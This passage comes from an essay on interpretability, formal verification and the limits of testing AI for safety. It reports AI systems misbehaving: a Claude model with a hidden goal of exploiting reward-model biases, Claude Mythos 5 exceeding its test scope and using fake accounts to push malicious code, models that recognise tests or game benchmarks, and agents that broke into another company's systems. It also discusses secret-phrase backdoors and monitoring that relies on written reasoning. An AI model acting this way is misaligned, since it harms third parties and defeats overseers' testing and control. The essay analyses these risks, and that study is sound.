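where y is the real output of a layer, ŷ the transcoder's prediction, aᵢ the activity of feature i and dᵢ the size of that feature's effect on the output. The constants c and λ control the penalty. Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1 and then levels off, the second sum roughly counts the active features. Without it, the transcoder could copy the layer accurately using features as tangled as the original neurons.

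The arrows in the graph are simple to calculate. If a feature has activity 2 and a connection of weight 0.6 to a later feature, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. With attention held fixed, these contributions add up exactly to the later feature's total input.

The group applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their largest transcoder for it had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active for each word or part of a word, and a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. In a smaller test model, substituting the features without the corrections gave the same next word as the original model in half of a set of moderately difficult cases.

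### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly supplied "Austin". Their attribution graph showed that the model used two methods. It identified the state and then its capital, as features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". It also used a weaker, memorised link directly from Dallas to Austin.

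The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer.

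The method can also reveal steps that are hard to guess from the output. When the model was asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made it write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The researchers found this kind of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

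These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then uncovers only a small fraction of what the model does. A trained user can usually understand the gist of a graph within an hour or two, but checking it takes longer.

Holding attention fixed is one reason for the failures. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, to a feature that marks text following the letter B. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention. Another reason is that the features miss some of the model's activity. For a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, the graph consisted almost entirely of corrections at the scrambled words, so the researchers could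 not trace why the model refused.

An explanation may also depend on features that are inactive. For example, the model has features that favour saying it cannot answer, which are active by default but are suppressed by features for a familiar name. If this happens when the model lacks the information to answer, it may make up an answer. The graph normally leaves out inactive features, so a researcher has to suspect that they matter before looking for them.

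Researchers can also mislabel the features they find. When a model adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the total while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes labelled a feature as responding to any sum ending in 5 when it responded only to the pair 6 and 9. They found the mistake because they could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every situation in which a model might deceive someone, so a similar mistake about a deception feature would be much harder to notice.

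### Newer tools and less ambitious aims

Some newer tools produce explanations that are easier to read but don't trace the detailed circuit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. They train the two copies together to bring the rebuilt pattern closer to the original. A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain much of the information in the pattern.

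Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with this tool were better at discovering what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a plausible description could be false. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

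Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from the middle layers of a model. It measures how much a small change in activity at one point affects later activity, and averages the results over many positions in the text. Some positions give very noisy measurements. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) reported an improved version that groups similar patterns of activity and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. It reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

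Single neurons may also be more useful than the superposition argument implies. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped show that most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead, which someone testing only the model's answers might have missed.

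Despite these advances, a complete explanation of a leading model is still not close. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing focus on fully understanding how networks work. It now gives more attention to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention and finding its causes. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

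One of Lindsey's reasons is a growing need to look inside models. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models could without writing any reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The change of priorities suggests that two of the field's leading teams do not expect a full explanation soon enough to rely on it for the systems they are building now, though it does not show that one is impossible.

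### Whether explanations will become reliable

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been among the more hopeful about explaining trained networks. Developers can currently discover most jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its rules, only by trying them. He thinks looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and identify what dangerous knowledge a model has. Better explanations could also make AI usable where a few mistakes would be very harmful, as in high-stakes finance.

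AI systems might do much of the explaining. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training an AI system on a large collection of experiments on another model, then rewarding it for correct answers to questions that people can verify. Users could then ask it whether the other model has a goal that model would not disclose. This would take advantage of how easy it is to run and repeat experiments on networks. But people have few verified answers to questions about hidden goals, except for models that researchers have deliberately given such goals. Those models may differ from ones that acquire hidden goals by accident.

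Nanda is much less optimistic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that no current approach, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. He still thinks interpretability research is worthwhile as one of several imperfect safeguards. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes Nanda as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

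Part of Nanda's argument is that it is very hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception have learned something definite, but researchers who find nothing may have missed it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is secretly deceptive, and a test would detect this half the time with no false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the chance of deception is still

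(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5 per cent.

A test that detected 99 per cent of deceptive models would reduce the probability that a model that passed was deceptive to about 0.1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that finding no problems through circuit tracing would be only modest evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance that the method would miss them.

One reader, commenting on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hiding in the rest. Another reader replied that explanations so far account for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model they cover. Nanda added that the 99.9 per cent might be a very long list of rules that make sense separately but have unexpected effects together. A superintelligent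 system might also be able to hide something in the part people thought they understood.

Others think researchers need to know much less. One commenter argues that an AI which is already close to aligned will tend either to help people align its successors or to deceive them more and more. If AI systems do fall into those two groups, researchers would only need to tell whether deception was high and rising or low and falling, which would be far easier than explaining the whole model. But a deceptive system would have an incentive to make its deception look low.

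A reader with experience in neuroscience doubted that better access would solve the underlying problem. The reader thought interpretability researchers often assume that neuroscience would succeed if neurons were easy to record and alter. In the reader's view, networks present mostly the same fundamental difficulties as brains, and interpretability researchers have more to learn from neuroscience's failures than from its successes. The Dallas experiment reasonably answers part of this objection, since nobody can replace one precise concept with another in a human brain. It is a weaker answer for behaviour that depends on thousands of features.

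Byrnes warns that an explanation of a brain-like AGI could be out of date before researchers finished it, because a system that keeps learning as a person does would acquire new concepts and change old ones. The things it learned last, perhaps including ideas that no person had ever had, would also be the hardest to label. The problem matters less for a released language model, because its weights are normally fixed and an explanation of one version remains true for as long as people use it.

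Direct optimisation would face the same problem if its developers solved continual learning. Researchers might be able to explain each change instead of explaining the whole system again. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after a short period of further training and found that the training reused functions the neurons already had. If later learning usually works this way, an existing explanation would need only limited revision. But a few rounds of training are weak evidence about the effects of years of experience, and a system that learned quickly could still change faster than people could check it.

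### Understanding how a network learns

People may be looking for the wrong kind of explanation. Lillicrap and Kording argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that, for now, we best understand a network by its objective, its architecture and its learning rule. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, all of which a student can understand. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in useful detail how it tells a cat from a dog.

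Lillicrap and Kording think this is partly because the world is complicated. Three rules are enough to avoid losing at noughts and crosses, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found a similar list for Go, and a network that recognises everyday objects has to store many facts that do not follow from any general principle. Adults know, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress a network trained on the ImageNet pictures to fewer than about 100,000 numbers, and even the compressed versions were not understandable.

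Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the kind of summary many neuroscientists hope for could reproduce what the brain does on complex tasks. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every atom, because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each neuron, however, may be different and carry the effects of experience since birth. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

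Some trained networks have a short explanation. Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples for a long time and then suddenly begin to solve new ones, which researchers call grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a network usually becomes simpler as this happens, apparently because it replaces many memorised cases with a general method. In 2023, Nanda and others worked out one such method in a network that did clock-like arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. The network treated each number as an angle and added the angles. However, most of what people know about balloons can't be reduced to a short rule the way arithmetic can.

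Lillicrap and Kording's standard applies to both brains and networks, and networks currently meet it much more fully. Engineers chose the objective, architecture and learning rule of every language model, while neuroscientists are still looking for the brain's. If Byrnes is right that the cortex uses a fairly simple algorithm, the builders of a brain-like AGI would understand their system about as well as today's developers understand language models. The builders of an emulation would understand theirs less well, because they could copy everything one person had learned without knowing what objective, if any, the learning served.

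This kind of understanding helps people build and improve a system, but it is little help in predicting what a particular system will do after training. Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude that had acquired a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the networks that score answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. Nobody could have identified this goal from the model's architecture and learning rule, because a model without it can have the same architecture and learning rule. The researchers found features inside the model that represented those biases and were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant.

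## The safety cost of deploying a mechanism nobody formally understands

Finding one hidden goal in a network does not show that it has no others. To rule them out, researchers would need to understand the network formally, which means well enough to specify exactly what it will do and prove it under stated assumptions. Engineers understand some simple machines this well, but nobody understands a brain or a large trained network to that standard. Anyone who deployed one as AGI would therefore have to rely mainly on tests.

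### The parts of a safety proof

A proof of safety needs a specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, and a model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The proof uses the model to show either that the system always meets the specification or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

Take a controller that heats a tank of water. The specification is that the water must never exceed 90°C. The model is that the heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute and the water never warms while the heater is off. The controller checks the temperature once a minute and turns the heater off at 85 degrees or above. If the water starts below 85 degrees, it can never pass 87, because the controller leaves the heater on only when the water is below 85, and the water then gains at most 2 degrees before the next check.

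This argument covers every sequence of events that the model allows, including those nobody has tried. It also lets the owner see when to stop relying on it. If somebody fits a stronger heater that adds 6 degrees a minute, the model will no longer describe the tank, and the water could reach almost 91 degrees even though the proof is still valid.

The proof relies only on the controller turning the heater off at 85 degrees. A neural network could make all the other decisions, for reasons nobody understood, as long as a simple switch overrode it at that temperature. People can therefore sometimes guarantee a system's behaviour without understanding its most complicated part, but they must be able to define the harm precisely and prevent it reliably.

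### What a clean test record proves

Without a proof, people have to infer a system's failure rate from trials. Suppose the system fails in a fraction p of cases, and each case is independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

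| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the testers would then need about 4.7 million.

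Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without its test driver intervening. They say its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of travelling that far without a failure. The record also applies only to similar traffic, and they point out that other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once used to them.

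A low failure rate may not be enough for a widely used system. A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail a thousand times a day. That might be tolerable if each failure were a wrong answer about train times, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Random trials also underestimate what a determined attacker can find. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safety rules within a day of release. In the worst case, somebody could train a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret phrase, and use cryptography to make that phrase practically impossible to discover.

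Knowing how a system's parts fit together can reduce the number of trials needed to test it. Suppose harm occurs only when two safeguards both fail. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, harm occurs once in a million cases. Testers could then run about 3,000 trials on each safeguard instead of three million on the whole system. But if the second safeguard misses a tenth of what the first misses, perhaps because developers trained both on similar data, harm occurs once in 10,000 cases. Testers need to know something about why the safeguards fail before they can assume that the failures are independent.

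Good behaviour in a test can also have more than one cause. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness that they were in a test.

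If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, three million trials without misbehaviour are no evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Even trials that a model doesn't recognise can mislead if its training has taught it to score well on them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Collecting more evidence can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation.

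### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in very capable systems. They propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, in which developers give such systems a quantitative guarantee based on a specification, a world model and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof or bound that other people can check.

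The strongest guarantee would be a proof that the system meets its specification for every input. A sound upper limit on the probability of a violation would be weaker, and an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computing would be weaker still. The AI could remain uninterpretable, because the verifier might need to check only its outputs. The same method would therefore work, in principle, for a trained network, a brain-like AGI or an emulation.

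Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow systems, such as a drone that must stay inside a safe region, but specifying how a general assistant should behave is much harder. Developers might require a chatbot never to give harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. They could instead require it never to give advice it believes is harmful. To check this, they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, so they would again face the problem of explaining the network.

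Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Human judges who rely on their general impressions are at level 1, hand-written rules for limited hazards are at level 3, and a complete statement of everything people might want is at level 7. They rank world models on a similar scale, with a trained simulator that nobody can interpret near the bottom and a model proven to follow from the laws of physics near the top. People can write accurate models by hand for aircraft controllers, but probably not for an economy. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems write the models as programs and human experts audit them.

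Even a very good world model can weaken a guarantee over a long period. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that relies on it for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million, this is 99 per cent after 10,000 steps but only 37 per cent after a million.

Critics think the proposal fails at the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could rarely get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive a strong guarantee. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same point about biology. Its speaker compares what one proposal requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology,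 since biologists do not know the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA and the calculations would also need quantum chemistry.

Human behaviour is another difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model of people would itself be an AGI and would probably be hard to interpret. They suggest that the world model could list a range of things each person might do, without predicting which, and the verifier could check them all. This works if the range is narrow, but a car that had to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians did could hardly move.

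The proposal's supporters also argue, more generally, that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, which would mean that a sufficiently accurate world model is possible. The first point is a good reason to write assumptions down. The second is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every way of causing harm, not just the one plan an attacker needs. A model can also predict well even if people cannot audit it.

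Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as they define the terms. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one assumed to be safe, and an AGI always matches or exceeds human ability. A construction like one Alan Turing used in 1936 illustrates the conflict. A program queries the system about whether the program will ever stop, then does the opposite of the answer. If the system gives no answer, the program runs for ever. Either answer would be false, so a safe system must give none. A person who trusts the system can therefore conclude that the program never stops, but the system cannot safely say so.

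The theorem depends on very strict definitions. A system that declined to answer a few contrived questions could still be far more capable than any person at useful work, and people might still prove that it avoids particular harms. The practical difficulties with specifications and world models are therefore more serious than the theorem.

### Networks with proofs

Researchers can already prove some properties of trained networks. The usual method follows a whole range of inputs through the network instead of one input at a time. Suppose a small network computes

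y = max(0, 2x) − max(0, x)

for any x between 1 and 2. The first term lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 2, so y must lie between 0 and 3. This is correct but loose, because y always equals x here and so lies between 1 and 2. The calculation allows the first term to be at its lowest while the second is at its highest, which no single x can cause. A verifier can tighten the result by splitting the range. For x between 1 and 1.5, the same method gives 0.5 to 2, and for the rest it gives 1 to 2.5. The cost comes from having to split again and again. If a verifier had to consider whether each of 300 neurons was on or off, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

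In an annual contest, teams compare verification tools on the same problems. One set of problems, ACAS Xu, uses 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs, but the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winning tool settled 2,575 cases in the main part of the contest, proving the required property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

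The largest network in the contest classified images and had 138 million parameters. The question was whether small changes to an image, affecting anywhere from one to all 150,528 of its pixels, could make the network misclassify it. Most of the other properties were also local, meaning they covered only inputs close to one example. Some problems required a property to hold everywhere in a bounded space, but those networks had only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The image-recognising transformers had at most 76,000 parameters because the team that proposed them had removed layers and attention units to make verification easier.

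One set of problems is closer to the concerns about chatbots. Its networks have about 4,000 parameters each and classify sentences. One of them has to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a robot. A language model first converts each sentence and several rephrasings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer for every list in a box that encloses them. A proof would hold for the whole box, but a new rephrasing might fall outside it, and the proof would not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

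Verifiers can also contain errors. Three of the contest's seven scored tools gave results that Kaulen and colleagues counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The tool that came second gave five of these results. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but failed on another because of tiny differences in rounding.

Circuit tracing explains what a model did on particular prompts, but mechanistic interpretability might also help to prove properties that hold for all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with 151 very small transformers that they trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks put about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the one just below it, then copy the number that gets the most.

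There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs because a larger model would have far too many inputs to check. One of their proofs uses the network's structure to show that the network must be correct on a sequence if it is correct on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers. Other proofs use more of the explanation of how the network works.

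| Method of proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | About 2 million | 70% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound on accuracy is only slightly lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the bound by 25 percentage points, even though the networks are as accurate as before. Without one mathematical trick for combining errors, the shortest proof's bound would fall to 35 per cent.

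The bound falls because a proof must allow for the worst case wherever the network's behaviour is unexplained. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.01. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel out, and their total is typically about 0.1 or less. But unless the proof rules out the possibility that they all point in the same direction, it must allow for a total of 1. In deeper networks, the errors can also grow from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why real errors stay small, in which case there would be no short proof that a network works well, even if it does.

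*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these proofs as a way to judge explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Later work has made more precise claims, but not about models of commercial size. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether part of a network makes the same decisions as a simple program on every input in a defined set. It states that it does not aim to verify whole language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still describes proof and verification work on circuits as limited to small models.

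### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs, such as the 2026 proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate, much simpler program checks every step.

AI that can write proofs removes one of the main reasons formal verification is rare: skilled people need a long time to write the proofs by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), for example, already applies this approach outside pure mathematics. AI could write conventional programs together with proofs that they work, and these could replace neural networks for some narrow tasks. Developers could also use verified software to build the switches and barriers around a network, which would make it harder for a capable AI to escape through a programming mistake.

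*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that verified software is worth having but cannot replace work on the safety of general AI. Developers who offered only verified tools would lose customers to competitors whose systems could do much more.

Even with a better prover, proving an AGI safe would require a precise specification of what "safe" means. Mathematicians stated the local smoothing conjecture precisely in 1991, so it was clear what a proof had to establish. Nobody has defined as precisely what it would mean for an AGI to avoid harming people. An AI could write a specification too, but people would still have to judge whether it matched what they wanted. If the specification forbade only messages containing certain dangerous words, a system could be proven to meet it and still give dangerous instructions in other words.

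AI might still make progress on networks themselves if the errors that look like noise to human researchers have a structure that an AI could find and use in a short proof. If they have no such structure, the proof will remain long however clever the prover is. The 2026 results make it worth testing whether the structure exists, but they came from problems that people had already stated mathematically.

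### Trust without a theory

A rule against using anything without formal understanding would exclude much that people already trust. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Aircraft designers cannot calculate every detail of turbulent air, so they use approximations, wind tunnels and test flights. Employers trust their staff without a theory of how neurons produce honesty.

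In medicine, large trials can make it reasonable to trust a mechanism nobody formally understands. In 1998 American doctors began to use RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Its maker withdrew it the next year because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. Trials of two later vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received the vaccine. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 vaccinated infants with no cases.

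But doctors found the problem in time to protect most children, because the vaccine harmed infants one at a time and doctors could stop using it. The infants' reactions also didn't depend on whether they were in a trial, whereas an AGI might behave differently when it recognises a test. One serious failure might also prevent people from withdrawing the AGI. Copies of the same AGI could all fail in the same situation, while one employee's dishonesty doesn't make all the others dishonest at once.

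Engineers have sometimes started without much theory, and developing it later saved lives. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory eventually reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. People could learn from those collapses because each one destroyed only one bridge.

People also limit how much they trust one another. Banks require two signatures for large payments, courts punish fraud, and no one person can do the work of a million. These limits do not depend on a theory of the brain, and developers can place similar ones on AI, such as restricted access and independent monitors. The empirical approach is therefore reasonable when failures are small, visible and reversible, but much weaker for a system that could overcome those limits.

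Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made an empirical case of this kind for the company's own models. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across all situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence included experience with earlier models and deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones. The limitations it listed included the possibility that models recognised tests more often than Anthropic believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they became larger.

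Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

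The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR says nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed. These limits make the agreement about low risk less reassuring than it would have been after a full independent investigation.

The review supports the empirical reply for the models it covered, since people can reasonably use a system they do not understand if it cannot do much damage. It also shows why that reply may not work for AGI. A safety argument that depends on limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable, and METR says the other evidence is not yet strong enough to replace it.

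### The standard applied to each route

Designed AI has the best chance of meeting the formal standard, because its builders could choose parts with properties they know how to prove. Bostrom's hope that programmers could prove theorems about an AGI's behaviour is a reason to prefer this kind of system. But nobody has built AGI this way yet, and anyone who tried would still need a specification and a world model.

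Trained networks do not meet the standard either. The existing proofs cover small networks or narrow questions, and leading language models are far larger and receive inputs that nobody can list. Brain-like AGI would probably have the same problem. Researchers might prove that its predictions improve with experience, but not what it would learn from particular experiences or how it would use that knowledge. Either kind of system could still run behind a verified barrier, but the barrier would only protect against harms that somebody had specified.

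An emulation would be the hardest kind of AGI to prove anything about, because its makers might not know what any of its circuits were for. They would instead rely on long experience of how people behave and on what is known about the person they copied, which is more evidence about the resulting mind than any other route starts with.

That evidence would apply only if the copy were faithful, including in how it changed with experience, and today's emulations cannot learn. It also comes from people who live at ordinary speed, have one body and depend on others. A copy that thought five times faster, or worked alongside a thousand duplicates of itself, would be in a situation no person has faced. Some people who were trustworthy in ordinary jobs have abused much smaller increases in power.

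## Where the machine's motives would come from

An emulation would start with the motives of the person it copied. The builders of a brain-like AGI would have to write its basic drives themselves. Today's neural networks learn human-like characters from text, and developers then reshape those characters with further training.

### What a copied person would want

People's values depend on their innate drives and on what they have learned since birth. A faithful emulation would include both, because it would copy the hypothalamus and brainstem along with the cortex. Its makers would not have to define fairness or happiness for it. Eth calls defining them "a Herculean task" for anyone designing an AGI from the ground up.

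Eth also argues that small copying errors may be tolerable because brains withstand minor disturbances. This is less reassuring about motives than about abilities. People with one form of frontotemporal dementia, for example, often lose their empathy while their memory is still fairly good. A copy with a similar fault might pass every test of memory and reasoning. Errors in the plasticity rules could also change its values after the tests.

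Psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, and Eth points out that no comparable expertise exists for designed AI. But psychologists developed their methods on people who, unlike emulations, could not be paused, duplicated or deleted, so the methods may be less reliable for emulations.

Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg, in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), focused mostly on dangers from the circumstances around emulation and much less on dangers from the copy's character. They thought emulation would probably be safer if it arrived while computers were still slow, because its effects would then be more gradual. They also thought computer security mattered a lot, because emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. Poor security would threaten the copies' motives too, since a thief could run a trustworthy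 person's copy in private and try to change its loyalties.

Copying also allows selection. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy in which emulations do almost all the work and the most profitable ones get copied most. Eth expects people to prefer uploading those they consider ethical, but concedes that market forces would presumably matter more in Hanson's world. Suppose that one emulation in 100 is willing to cheat customers, and that cheats gain 10 per cent more copies than honest workers in each round of copying. The odds of picking a cheat start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each round. After 50 rounds they are

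1.1⁵⁰ / 99 ≈ 1.19

which means that 54 per cent of the population are cheats, although no individual has changed. Hanson expects selection to favour some useful traits as well, such as patience and carefulness, and has weaker evidence that it would favour trustworthiness.

Emulations could also edit themselves. Eth thinks they would avoid becoming agents they did not want to be. But the mind judging each edit would be the product of earlier edits, so a series of small, acceptable changes could produce someone the original person would have rejected.

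### Bostrom's ranking and Eth's revision

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom ranks neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous of the three routes because it is messy and lacks safeguards. Eth agrees, but they differ over the other two routes. Bostrom seems to prefer that de novo AGI come before emulation. De novo AGI would not be limited by the brain's design, so it would eventually be more powerful, and people would have to survive its arrival whether or not they already had emulations. Building emulations first would therefore mean two dangerous transitions instead of one.

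Eth replies that the first transition would be fairly safe and would make the second one safer. Billions of human minds already exist and none has taken over the world, so the first emulations probably would not either. The brain's messy design would also make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly, which would give people time to stop a dangerous one. Emulations of intelligent, ethical people could then work on de novo AGI, thinking faster than biological people and giving an AI far more feedback about human values.

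Simple probability shows how much help they would have to give. Let e be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, d the chance when people build de novo AGI alone, and d′ the chance when emulations help. Building emulations first is safer if

1 − (1 − e)(1 − d′) < d

If e is 5 per cent and d is 30 per cent, emulations need only reduce the second risk to below about 26 per cent. If e is 20 per cent, they must reduce it to below 12.5 per cent.

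Eth's case for a large reduction relies partly on Hanson's estimate that emulations might think about 1,000 times faster than people. The 2026 memo on emulation predicts only one to five times human speed, at a much higher cost than AI. Eth also acknowledges that a fiercely competitive emulation economy might rush to build de novo AGI and neglect safeguards.

Eth summarises the ranking as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a brain, it first becomes less safe, because it is messier, and then much safer once it is close enough to a whole brain to contain human values. This assumes that messiness and human values both depend on how closely the design resembles a brain. Language models are a counterexample, because their structure has little in common with a brain's, yet they are very messy inside and have learned a great deal about human values from text. Eth's curve therefore gives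 no reason to rank brain-like AGI below a trained network. Justifying that ranking would require comparing their motives.

### The empty reward function

Byrnes has written the most detailed account of what would motivate a brain-like AGI. He argues that researchers who copied only the cortex's algorithm would copy the ability to learn but not the drives, which come from the steering subsystem. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts he has since revised, he writes that programmers would have a "reward function slot" in their code and could put whatever they wanted in it.

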